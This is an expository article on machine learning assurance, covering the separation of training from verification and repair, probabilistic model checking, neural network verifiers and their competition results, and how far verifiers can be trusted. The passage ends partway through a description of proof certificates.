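# Separating Model Verification and Repair from Training in Machine Learning Assurance

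## Training, checking and repair as separate steps

Machine learning assurance is the work of showing, with evidence that others can examine, that a model learned from data meets its requirements. One way to organise this work is to use separate components to train the model, check the finished model against written requirements, and repair the model or its data when the check fails. This separation is useful because training reduces a single measure of error, which may not include the most important requirement.

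Controllers for cars show the weakness. Developers often train them to imitate human drivers, adjusting the controller until its predicted path lies close to the path the human took. This training does not take collisions into account. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, tested one such controller, VaVAM, in a simulator built from real driving logs. Its plans strayed a median of 1.2 m from the human path in drives that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in drives that the car completed. The plans come from different traffic situations, so the comparison does not prove that close imitation causes crashes, but it makes close imitation a poor sign of safety. Clearer evidence comes from smoothing each plan before the car executed it. This changed the average error against the human path by 3 cm, while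 a driving score that combines progress along the route with collisions, road-keeping and comfort rose from 23.1 to 39.6.

Two other papers from 2026 support this. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the openpilot driving software, found that longer imitation training gave the lowest path error in its group of variants but also added the most at-fault failures, so a developer choosing within that group by path error alone would have picked the variant with the most added failures. The overall score did not change by a clear margin. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) measured red-light violations directly. Two variants with more emphasis on traffic rules reduced the red-light overshoot rate from the baseline policy's 7.3% to 6.8%, but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to about 4%.

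### The terms

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model's error on a set of example data is small. The result is the trained model. A property, or specification, is a precise written requirement on the model's behaviour. For example, "When a slow vehicle appears ahead, the car changes lane or reduces speed with probability above 0.99" is precise enough for a program to check, while "Drive safely" is too vague.

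Verification checks whether a trained model satisfies a property, and formal verification does so with a proof that covers every input in scope. Testing runs the model on a finite sample of inputs and supports only a statistical conclusion. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) places both activities in a separate stage after learning. The tests use data that developers produced independently of the training data, and may include cases chosen to probe a requirement. If the model fails, developers return to the data or learning stage.

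If a trained model fails a check, going back to an earlier step can mean starting over. Repair is a narrower response that changes as little as possible. Model repair changes the trained model's parameters directly so that the required property holds. Data repair changes the training data so that a model retrained on it satisfies the property.

### Trusted Machine Learning

*Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models* (Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest early statement of the modular design. Its example is a controller for a car that comes up behind a slow vehicle. The paper models the controller as a Markov chain, a finite set of states with a fixed probability for each move from one state to the next. The chain has seven states, such as "moving to left lane" and "same lane, reduced speed". Training sets the probabilities by maximum likelihood, without applying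 any safety rule. Each probability equals the share of recorded moves out of a state that went to a given next state in simulated driving traces.

The rule is added afterwards, written in PCTL, a logic for statements about probability and time. The requirement quoted above becomes Pr>0.99[F(changedLane or reducedSpeed)], where F means "eventually". A model checker, a program that automatically verifies a system of states and transitions, then tests whether the chain satisfies it. The learned controller met this requirement. It failed a requirement that the car slow down with probability above 0.8, which model repair could fix, and another that it slow down with probability below 0.1, which needed data repair. Because these last two requirements contradict each other, the case study tests each branch of the design but is not evidence that the car became safer.

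Another approach is to build the property into the model from the start. Ghosh and colleagues considered multiplying the model by the property to form a combined "product" model, but rejected this because the number of states often grows exponentially. The other option is to build the property into the training objective, which has its own drawbacks.

Model repair predates Trusted Machine Learning. Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues defined it in 2011, in *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems*, for systems that engineers had written down by hand, including a model of an attack on the internet's domain-name servers. In one of their small examples, coin tosses imitate a die, and a fair coin gives each face probability 1/6. If a one must come up with probability at most 1/8, repair means biasing the coin at each toss by the least total amount that meets this requirement. Češka, Dehnert and colleagues,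 in *Model Repair Revamped* (2019), credit this work with introducing the problem. Bartocci and colleagues in turn acknowledge a 1999 method for systems without probabilities, which added and deleted transitions without considering how much they changed the system. Trusted Machine Learning applied repair to a model learned from data, so the data could be repaired as well as the model.

Two years later Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, in *Model, Data and Reward Repair*, extended the design to Markov decision processes. These are chains in which a controller chooses among actions and a reward function scores the states it reaches. The extension brought a further option, reward repair, which changes the reward function so that the policy that is optimal under it satisfies the property. The whole sequence runs as follows:

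1. Learn a model from the data and ignore the property.
2. Check the model. If the property holds, release the model.
3. If it does not hold, repair the transition probabilities or the reward function, and check the result.
4. If no permitted repair of that kind works, repair the data, train again on the repaired data, and check the new model.
5. If that fails too, report that the learned model cannot satisfy the property by these means.

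A report that repair failed shows only that no safe model lies within the changes the user allowed; one may still exist outside them. SRI International's *Systems and methods for machine learning using a trusted model*, the patent for which Ghosh, Lincoln and Ramamurthy applied in June 2017, describes a system that first tries larger changes than the user originally allowed. If nothing works, the system sends a notice that the model is not trusted, and the user may then adjust the requirement and try again. This is sensible because a requirement can be badly drafted, but a pass on the second attempt may reflect a weaker requirement rather than a better model. A reader of the result needs both versions of the requirement to tell which.

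The patent also allows a less strict test. A "trust score" can measure the share of requirements that the model satisfies, so a model that meets half of them scores 50, and the system releases any model whose score exceeds a threshold. A model released as trusted on this basis may fail a stated requirement. Anyone assessing such a pipeline therefore needs the list of properties and the result for each, with the score as a summary.

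### The definitions

The 2018 paper states the repair problems formally. Training applies the learning procedure ML to the data D and produces the model M = ML(D). M ⊨ φ means that M satisfies the property φ. The user supplies a penalty for each change and a set of feasible repairs, Feas.

Model repair: given M, φ and Feas(M), find M* in Feas(M) such that M* ⊨ φ and cost(M, M*) is as small as possible.

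Data repair: given D, φ and Feas(D), find D* in Feas(D) such that ML(D*) ⊨ φ and cost(D, D*) is as small as possible.

Reward repair has the same form as model repair, except that only the reward function may change. Repair of a Markov chain usually minimizes the sum of the squared changes to its probabilities, and Bartocci and colleagues let the user weight some changes more heavily than others. Data repair, in the examples, drops as few records as possible, and the user can protect records known to be reliable.

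In the 2011 definition and in both versions of Trusted Machine Learning, model repair can change the probability of an existing transition but cannot add or remove one. A manoeuvre that never occurs in the traces has probability zero under maximum likelihood, and neither this kind of repair nor dropping records can raise it. If nobody in the recorded data brakes on a bend, the pipeline cannot produce a controller that does without new data or a change to the model's structure. The patent allows structural changes, such as splitting states or adding transitions. Even when every transition is present, a solution may not exist. Bartocci and colleagues give a chain in which adjusting the one free parameter can never bring the probability of reaching certain states below 2/3.

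Data repair is never wholly separate from training. Its condition includes the learning procedure, ML, which is absent from the condition for model repair. To repair a model, one needs only the finished model, the property and a list of what may change. To repair data, one must also be able to run the learning procedure or write its result as a formula, because a repaired dataset is tested by checking the model learned from it.

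Both definitions also include only one requirement, φ. If a user has ten requirements and gives the repair component one, only the preference for small changes protects the other nine, and the cost of a change is its distance in probabilities or records, not the harm it does.

### What passes between the components

The patent describes a separate module for each step. The table lists each module's inputs and outputs, and the limits of the information available to it.

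| Component | Receives | May change | Hands on | Has no information on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data and, on later rounds, repaired data or a repaired reward | The model's parameters | A trained model | The property, which training ignores |
| Checking | The trained model and the property | Nothing | A verdict, often with a counterexample (a run that breaks the property) | Whether the model matches the real system, and whether the property captures what people wanted |
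| Model repair | The failed model, the property, the permitted changes and their cost | The permitted parameters | A changed model, or a report that no solution exists | Whether the data support the new values, and requirements outside the property |
| Reward repair | The model, its reward function and the property | The reward function | A corrected reward and the policy that follows from it | Whether the new reward still reflects the aims of the people whose behaviour supplied the old one |
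| Data repair | The data, the property, the permitted operations and the learning procedure | The data, by those operations | A changed dataset for retraining, or a report that no solution exists | Whether a dropped record was an error or a true observation |

A formal proof applies only to the model and the property that were checked. Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that model checking explores every state of a finite model, and that its guarantees hold for the model and not for the original system. In the lane-change example, the model has seven states, and the proof does not cover wet roads if those states leave them out. The property can also be too weak. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a car that slows down long after it should have would satisfy the formula. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a real controller would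 need versions of such properties with time limits.

Data repair carries a different risk, because it can discard accurate records of how people really drive along with faulty ones. The stated reason for dropping records is that some are noisy or corrupt, but the definition includes no test for corruption. The optimiser removes whichever records let the retrained model satisfy the property at the lowest penalty, so someone who knows the data has to check the discarded records.

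The loop of checking and repair remains in use, but the two steps now exchange more information. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) present ReachECO, which starts from a trained controller and computes a set that contains every state the system could reach. If that set includes an unsafe state, ReachECO searches backwards for an earlier action that would have avoided it. For example, a car may already be going too fast for braking to prevent a collision, so the repair has to change an action several steps earlier. ReachECO patches only the affected regions of the controller and resumes the check from the earliest step that the patch could influence. Kresse and colleagues prefer patching to retraining because retraining changes the controller everywhere and can introduce new failures in situations the controller used to handle.

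The repair uses the details of the failed check, which are far more useful than a bare "no" would have been. Good repair therefore makes the components more dependent on each other. The results cover three benchmark control tasks and one family of controllers, which can be patched locally because they divide the input space into cells. These results do not show that an ordinary neural network could be patched as neatly.

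### Separate components, teams and organisations

In the literature on repair, "separate" describes software rather than people or institutions. The SRI patent illustrates the training, checking and repair modules on a single computing device and notes that an implementer may combine or divide them. One engineer can be responsible for all of them. In the 2016 case study, the model checker PRISM both produced the formula that guided the model repair and was the tool for checking properties, so a fault in PRISM could have affected both the repair and its confirmation.

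Separating teams is a management measure. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends in its AI Risk Management Framework that the people who verify and validate models be different from those who build and use them. NIST's *Appendix A* adds that, ideally, the people who verify and validate models are also different from those who test and evaluate them. Such a team still works for the developer and may depend on the developer for its budget, data and access to the model.

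Assigning these steps to separate organisations removes some of that dependence but can limit the evaluator's access to information. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, describes self-assessments and independent evaluations as important in different ways. A developer assessing its own system has better access to the relevant material, and outside evaluations often start from its assessment. A formally independent evaluator who can see only what the developer provides may be poorly informed about the system.

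Separating training, checking and repair does not make the checking independent. A company can run five modules with one team, or have its checking team report to the manager who promised the release date. Independent checking is also possible without separate steps, since an outside laboratory can test a model that its makers trained in one undivided program. Ashmore and colleagues point out that "validation" in machine learning usually means the repeated evaluation developers use to tune their own training, whereas in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A claim that a model "passed validation" could therefore mean that an outsider examined it or that only its makers did.

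The modular design leaves a technical question and an assurance question open. The technical question is whether a checker can produce reliable results on realistic models, and whether a repair can satisfy the failed property without breaking something that worked before. The assurance question is whether separating the steps gives an outside party evidence to rely on, or only a more orderly version of the developer's claims.

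## Checking a trained model against a written property

A checker needs a frozen model, meaning one whose parameters no longer change, a range of inputs and a requirement on the output. The parameters must be fixed because a proof about one set of parameters does not apply to another. The range and the requirement together make up the property. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) writes the property as a pair of sets, X for the inputs in scope and Y for the acceptable outputs. A network f satisfies the property when f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample.

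The check can end in three ways:

- **Holds:** the checker has proved the property for every input in scope.
- **Violated:** the checker has found a counterexample. For a neural network, anyone can confirm it by running the network once on that input.
- **Undecided:** the checker ran out of time or memory, or its method was too coarse to settle the matter.

Whoever sets up a pipeline should decide in advance what happens to a model when checking doesn't establish whether it satisfies the property. If an undecided result counts as a pass, a model can get through because it is hard to check.

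### Models made of states and probabilities

The lane-change requirement Pr>0.99[F(changedLane or reducedSpeed)] means that, with probability above 0.99, the car eventually changes lane or reduces speed. A model checker such as PRISM turns this requirement into a set of equations with one unknown for each state.

For example, in a smaller chain with invented numbers, a car starts in the state "following". From there, on each move, it starts moving left with probability 0.5, reduces speed with probability 0.3, collides with probability 0.05, or stays in "following" with probability 0.15. From "moving left" it completes the lane change with probability 0.9 and drops back to "following" with probability 0.1.

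Let p be the probability of eventually reaching one of the two wanted states from "following", and q the same probability from "moving left". The wanted states themselves count as 1. "Collision" counts as 0, since no transition leads out of it. Each remaining state's value is the average of the values of the states that can come next, weighted by the transition probabilities:

p = 0.5q + 0.3 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.15p

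q = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1p

Putting the second equation into the first gives p = 0.75 + 0.2p, so p = 0.9375. This is below 0.99, so the verdict is "violated".

For large chains, a model checker often sets p and q to 0, works out the right-hand sides, puts the results back in and repeats until the values settle. Here p goes from 0 to 0.3, then 0.795, then about 0.884, and approaches 0.9375. The value after two rounds, 0.795, is exactly the probability of reaching a wanted state within two moves, so the same calculation can also check a requirement with a deadline.

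A counterexample to a probability requirement is usually a set of runs. The property allows failure in just under 1% of cases, so a single failed run is a counterexample only if its own probability is at least 1%. In this chain, the run that goes straight from "following" to "collision" is enough by itself because it has probability 0.05.

The result covers every possible run, including those that alternate between "following" and "moving left" many times. The main obstacle is the number of states. If a system has ten parts and each part can be in seven states, the whole system can have 7¹⁰ states, about 282 million. If the check runs out of memory on such a model, it ends without establishing whether the property holds.

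### A neural network small enough to check by hand

Most neural networks take continuous inputs, so a checker cannot go through the cases one at a time and has to reason about whole ranges. Many networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. The following network has one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1

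The property is that y never exceeds 0.6.

Bound propagation carries the input range through the network one operation at a time. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, keeps only a lowest and a highest value at each step:

1. x lies between 0 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
2. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.

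An upper bound of 0.6 or less would have proved the property. The bound of 1 does not settle whether the property holds, because y might exceed 0.6 or the bound might be loose. Here it is loose, because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as if their inputs could vary separately. For y to equal 1, the first ReLU would need x = 1 while the second would need x to be at most 0.5, which is impossible.

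We can prove the property by splitting the range at x = 0.5. From 0 to 0.5, the second ReLU gives zero and the network reduces to y = x, which is at most 0.5. From 0.5 to 1, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The output never exceeds 0.5 in either half, so the property holds for every input in the range. Testing a million values of x would have supported this conclusion but not proved it.

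This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds, splits any case that the bounds don't settle, and repeats the process on the new cases. It stops when it has proved every case or found a counterexample. A split can divide the input range, separate the inputs that switch a particular ReLU on from those that switch it off, or do both, as the cut at 0.5 does.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits needed. On the right-hand half, plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1, so a verifier using it would have to cut that half into five pieces to prove y ≤ 0.6. Proving y ≤ 0.51 would take fifty pieces. Linear bounds avoid this by keeping x in the formula. ReLU(z) is never smaller than z, so replacing the second ReLU with x − 0.5 gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which proves y ≤ 0.6 without any split. ReLU(z) is also never smaller than 0, but using that bound gives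 only y ≤ x, and so an upper bound of 1. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound here and gives an upper bound on y of 1 − 0.5α, so any α of at least 0.8 proves the property. Modern verifiers search for good values of α automatically.

In larger networks the bounds get looser from layer to layer, and splitting becomes necessary again. Each ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of possible cases, so 300 of them allow more than 10⁹⁰ cases. Branch and bound is practical only when tight bounds close most branches early.

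### Searching for violations

Boetius and colleagues also formulate verification as a minimisation problem. They define a function that is zero or positive exactly when an output is acceptable, and the verifier searches for its smallest value over the inputs in scope. For the property y ≤ 0.6, the function can be 0.6 − y, whose smallest value is 0.1, so the property holds. For y ≤ 0.4, the smallest value of 0.4 − y is −0.1, so the property fails, and any input from 0.5 to 1 is a worst counterexample.

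A falsifier looks for low values of this function without trying to prove that it has found the lowest. A common method, projected gradient descent, starts from some input, moves it in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and returns it to the permitted range if it steps outside. For the property y ≤ 0.4, a search that starts at x = 0.1 moves upwards and finds a counterexample once it passes 0.4. For y ≤ 0.6, the search finds no counterexample, but it could also find none if a violation lay in a narrow region it never entered.

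Boetius and colleagues call a search method complete if it is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists. A complete verifier has this guarantee only if it is given enough time, so it can reach a deadline without an answer. A falsifier lacks the guarantee, but most tools run one first because a quick counterexample makes the slower proof attempt unnecessary.

### What current verifiers can decide

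The best public measure of these tools is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and all the instances in a benchmark may take at most six hours in total. A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, loses 150 for a wrong one and scores nothing if it reaches no verdict.

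*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the main track, or 95%. It won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The two percentages do not show a trend, because the 2026 main track included several benchmarks that were outside it in 2025.

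The averages also hide large differences. The table gives the winner's results on six of the 2025 benchmarks.

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Time limit per instance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Classifying images with small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 62.5% |
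| Classifying images in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 64.5% |
| Classifying images in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 87.5% |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,000 | At most 20 minutes on average | 100% (18 of 18) |

The sentence classifiers alone supplied 1,080 of the 2,699 instances in the main track. Without them the winner's share falls to 92%.

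The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table was solved completely and one of the smallest groups was not, partly because the properties being checked were different. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change, whereas the transformer properties let every pixel change by up to 1/255 of its range. The transformer benchmark also excluded instances that a simple method could prove or a strong attack could break, and it used transformers shrunk to two or three layers. The 62.5% score was therefore measured on cases selected to be hard, using very small models.

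Another benchmark shows how much the choice of properties affects results. Before the 2026 competition, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each, and only 5% timed out. These classifiers had been trained in a way designed to make verification easier. The benchmark contained 60 of the 60,000 properties, with slow and unsolved ones deliberately over-represented, and the competition winner solved 63% of the 60.

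Results have improved on some fixed targets. On the two CIFAR-100 networks, the share solved by the winner rose from 64.5% in 2025 to 80% in 2026. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal 2026 entry, solved 1,551 main-track instances (46%) using a gradient search followed by linear bounds, with no branching. This gives a rough idea of what a team without specialist knowledge could expect. The remaining gap to 94% reflects better bounds, branching and extensive engineering. Much of that engineering no longer requires human programmers. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances with code that its makers produced in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code.

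A verifier "solves" an instance by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. In 2025 the winning verifier solved 43 of 45 instances on traffic-sign recognition, and all 43 were violations. On the sentence classifiers, it proved 433 properties and found counterexamples to 647, although the classifiers had been trained to be robust on those same regions. A supplier's report that a verifier "solved 100% of properties" therefore doesn't show whether the model passed any of them. Some tools in both years also gave wrong verdicts, so the reliability of a count of proofs depends on the verifier that produced it.

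### Why language models mostly get tests

The sentence classifiers are the closest thing to a language model in these competitions, but they are still far from being one. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark's makers shorten to 30 numbers, and the small classifier labels that list. To build a property, the makers generate variations of a sentence with the same meaning, convert them to numbers and draw the smallest box that contains them. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

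The proof covers the classifier and the box but not the language model that produced the numbers. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, so the proof may not cover a sentence that a user types later. Many points inside the box may correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample can be a list of numbers that no user's text could produce. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this mismatch between real objects and the numbers that represent them the embedding gap.

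A full-sized chatbot is even harder to verify. It has billions of parameters, while the largest network in the table has 138 million. It generates its answer piece by piece and feeds each piece back in as input, so a verifier would have to follow an enormous number of possible continuations. A requirement such as "gives no harmful medical advice" also does not define acceptable outputs precisely enough for a program to check.

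Developers of such models therefore rely mostly on tests. If a model produces no failures on 3,000 prompts drawn independently from the kind that users send, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.1%. At a million conversations a day, this would still allow up to a thousand failures. The figure also doesn't cover people who choose prompts to break the model. Testers check for such attacks by deliberately searching for failures, but like a falsifier, this search cannot prove that none exist.

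Formal verification can still be useful for components around a language model. A small filter that screens requests, or a controller that decides which actions the system may take, can be simple enough to prove properties of, though the proof applies only to that component.

### Where properties come from

Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties of neural networks into three groups. Some follow from the geometry of the data and need no knowledge of what the data mean. The most common is local robustness, which requires that a small change to a known input cause only a small change in the output:

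for every x, if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

Here x̂ is the known input, ‖·‖ measures distance, and ε and δ are small numbers that someone has to choose. Other properties extend such requirements to every possible input and are harder to state and prove. Domain-specific properties come from people who know the task. The engineers who designed ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, wrote its properties. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. In other benchmarks, the properties come from physical limits, such as the maximum power a transmission line may carry.

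Robustness properties are popular because a script can produce thousands of them from a dataset, but each covers only a small neighbourhood of inputs. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the properties cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. The 2025 winner solved 99% of those instances, but this provides very little evidence about larger movements, such as the robot turning its head. Developers would prefer to cover all realistic inputs, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that these usually have no precise mathematical definition. Developers therefore usually check small regions around the training examples instead.

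The thresholds deserve the same scrutiny. For a power-grid benchmark, the proposers adjusted the disturbance size and the permitted violation according to whether a simple attack could easily break the property. This is a reasonable way to make a competition interesting, but it would be circular in an assurance case because the requirement would partly describe what the model already did.

Even a sensible requirement can be mistranslated into the checker's language. The competition's format describes counterexamples, so the writer has to restate "y is at most 0.6 for every x" as "find an x for which y exceeds 0.6". A mistake in this step makes the verifier check a different property. If the writer reverses the ends of an input range, the range contains no inputs, and every property holds. Such errors are easy to miss because the full file for one image-robustness property can run to a couple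 of thousand lines, even though the property can be written in one line of mathematics. Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let people write the short version and generate the long one automatically. The 2026 competition also introduced a stricter version of its format, with a formal grammar and support for properties that compare several networks.

ACAS Xu gives the advice with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers choose the class with the highest. An engineer who assumed the usual convention could prove that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score without showing whether the system ever gives that advice.

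The benchmark has ten properties and 45 networks but only 186 instances, because it checks four of the properties on every network and the other six on one network each. The five inputs describe only one other aircraft, so no proof covers an encounter with more than one. Each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment, but whether the aircraft stay apart depends on how they move after each piece of advice. Proving that they stay apart requires a model of their motion as well as the network.

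A proof covers only the property that was written down. The two-ReLU network satisfies y ≤ 0.6, but so would a network that always outputs −1,000. If its owner wanted y to follow x across the whole range, the network is wrong at x = 0.9, where it outputs 0.5, even though the proof is correct. The proof would also be correct but useless if the limit should have been 0.06 and someone misplaced the decimal point. Improving the verifier would not reveal either problem.

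Some of these mistakes are easy to catch. A team can test each property on a model built to violate it, such as a network that always outputs 1 for the property y ≤ 0.6. If the verifier reports that the property holds, the likely cause is an empty input range or an incorrectly negated requirement. To find missing requirements, people who know the task can read the list of properties and look for harmful behaviour that would satisfy all of them.

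## How far the checker itself can be trusted

A team that checks its models with a separate verifier no longer has to trust the training code, but it does have to trust the verifier. Anyone can confirm a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample, but there is usually no similar check when the verifier reports that a property holds. A bug in the verifier can therefore lead the team to accept an unsafe model as proven safe.

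A false result of this kind appeared in VNN-COMP 2023. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed a benchmark of vision transformers, and no tool in the competition found a counterexample to any of its properties. Marabou, a rival verifier, reported that all of them held. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou's results were later found to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver. The competition usually guards against such errors by comparing verdicts, since a counterexample from one tool refutes another's claimed proof. A powerful verifier looks most useful when it alone reaches an answer, but then there is no other verdict to compare.

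### Testing verifiers on known violations

Zhou and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with known answers. It contains 26 small networks with 206 planted violations, which strong automated attacks fail to find. Each planted violation makes its property false, so a verifier that reports that the property holds must have a bug. The team tested four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou, with a limit of 100 seconds per property.

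| Verifier | False "holds" verdicts | Networks affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 when splitting on activations, 7 when splitting the input range | Two with average pooling | A bug in the auto_LiRPA library |
| NeuralSAT | 10 when splitting on activations, 4 when splitting the input range | The same two | The same bug |
| Marabou 2023 | 29 | One with the tanh function, two vision transformers | Unknown; its developers suspect the link to the Gurobi solver |
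| Marabou 2024 | 0 | None, but it does not support the transformers | |
| PyRAT | 0 | None, but it does not support the transformers | |

Average pooling slides a window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. The window's width and the distance it moves each time are separate settings, but auto_LiRPA's code treated them as equal. When they differed, the library gave wrong bounds without warning. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT rely on this library, so agreement between them did not rule out the bug. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

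Comparing verdicts would not have exposed Marabou's 29 errors either. No other verifier found the violation in any of those cases, so a comparison would have shown one "holds" and several undecided results.

Producing no false claims on the benchmark is also limited evidence that a verifier is sound, because a verifier that returns few definite results has few chances to return a wrong one. PyRAT produced no false claims, but on the simplest image networks it proved only 25% of the ordinary properties, against 45% for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark can reveal bugs in the kinds of network it includes, but it cannot prove that a verifier has no bugs.

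### Proving that the method is sound

A false "holds" can come from a wrong formula or from an error in coding a correct one. For a ReLU whose input z lies between −0.5 and 0.5, a common upper bound on the output is the line 0.5z + 0.25, which meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and lies above it in between. The line 0.5z + 0.2 would give tighter bounds, but it is unsound because at z = 0.5 it gives 0.45, while the ReLU outputs 0.5.

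Researchers have traditionally proved such rules by hand. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, which does this automatically. A developer writes the rule in a small language called ConstraintFlow, and ProveSound tries to prove that the resulting bounds contain every value a network could produce, whatever the network's architecture. It does not examine the code that later implements the rule, so a verifier could use a proved rule and still mishandle pooling windows as auto_LiRPA did.

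Another approach is to write the verifier in a language that also supports proofs about programs. *TorchLean* (2026) does this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. TorchLean's interval arithmetic has been proved sound, but rebuilding the full α,β-CROWN search in Lean was still under way when the paper appeared.

### The gap between exact and rounded arithmetic

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves something about an idealised network. The proof treats every value as a real number with unlimited digits, while the deployed network rounds its results as it goes, often to about seven significant digits. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate the difference with SoftSign, a function used inside some networks:

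SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

With exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but x = 15.0000029 gives about 0.9374999. A verifier that works with real numbers could correctly prove that the function never decreases, but the program would still violate that property.

The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0, because the format cannot represent −99,999,999 and rounds it to −100,000,000. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, ONNX, the standard file format for trained networks, does not specify the order of operations. Software may also merge layers or choose a different algorithm to run faster, so one file can produce different outputs on different machines.

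A wide margin protects against small errors. The two-ReLU network in the previous section never exceeds 0.5, so rounding in the seventh digit cannot take it past its limit of 0.6. A margin helps less when tiny differences can change a network's output completely. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depended on the machine that ran them, and these networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Because the networks were designed to mislead verifiers, the result doesn't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary model. The result matters most to an outsider who has reason to distrust the developer.

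One response is to verify the program itself, using tools that follow the rounding exactly. Manino and colleagues tested eight such software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs, each with a property to check and an expected verdict. The programs range from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the tools on average gave correct verdicts 11% of the time and wrong ones 3% of the time, and reached no verdict on the rest.

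Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms, which waste time but do not lead to the release of an unsafe model. The other ten were false "safe" verdicts, all from a tool called PeSCo, which gave only 34 "safe" verdicts in total. CBMC solved the most programs, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC solved 162 with no errors. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, though they ran it unchanged. On the benchmark's reinforcement-learning controllers, which have only 64 to 256 neurons per layer, CBMC solved 80 of 296 cases and the other seven tools solved none.

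ESBMC's history shows why an assurance record should name the exact version of a verifier. A fault in one of its algorithms produced 295 wrong verdicts, and its developers discovered the fault only after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared. The 2024 release gave no wrong verdicts. The 2025 release solved 231 programs but got ten others wrong, and the 2026 release solved only 114 but gave no wrong verdicts.

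Rounding can also make a counterexample disappear. When Manino and colleagues translated 208 violated properties from VNN-COMP into C, they could not reproduce two of the violations. A team should therefore run each counterexample on the deployed program before repairing the model. A network that uses integers avoids the problem with the order of additions but requires verifiers designed for integer arithmetic.

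### How a proof certificate works

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, judged that proving a whole mature verifier correct would be nearly infeasible. Such a proof would also need updating whenever the code changed. A proof certificate avoids both problems by providing evidence for each verdict.

The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a method from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a safety policy. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, and so does not need to trust whoever wrote it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives two conditions for using this approach with neural networks. The checker must be much simpler than the verifier, and there must be strong guarantees that the checker's own code is correct.

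Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to Marabou. The process has three steps:

1. **Search.** The verifier splits the problem into cases, as in branch and bound, until every case leads to a contradiction.
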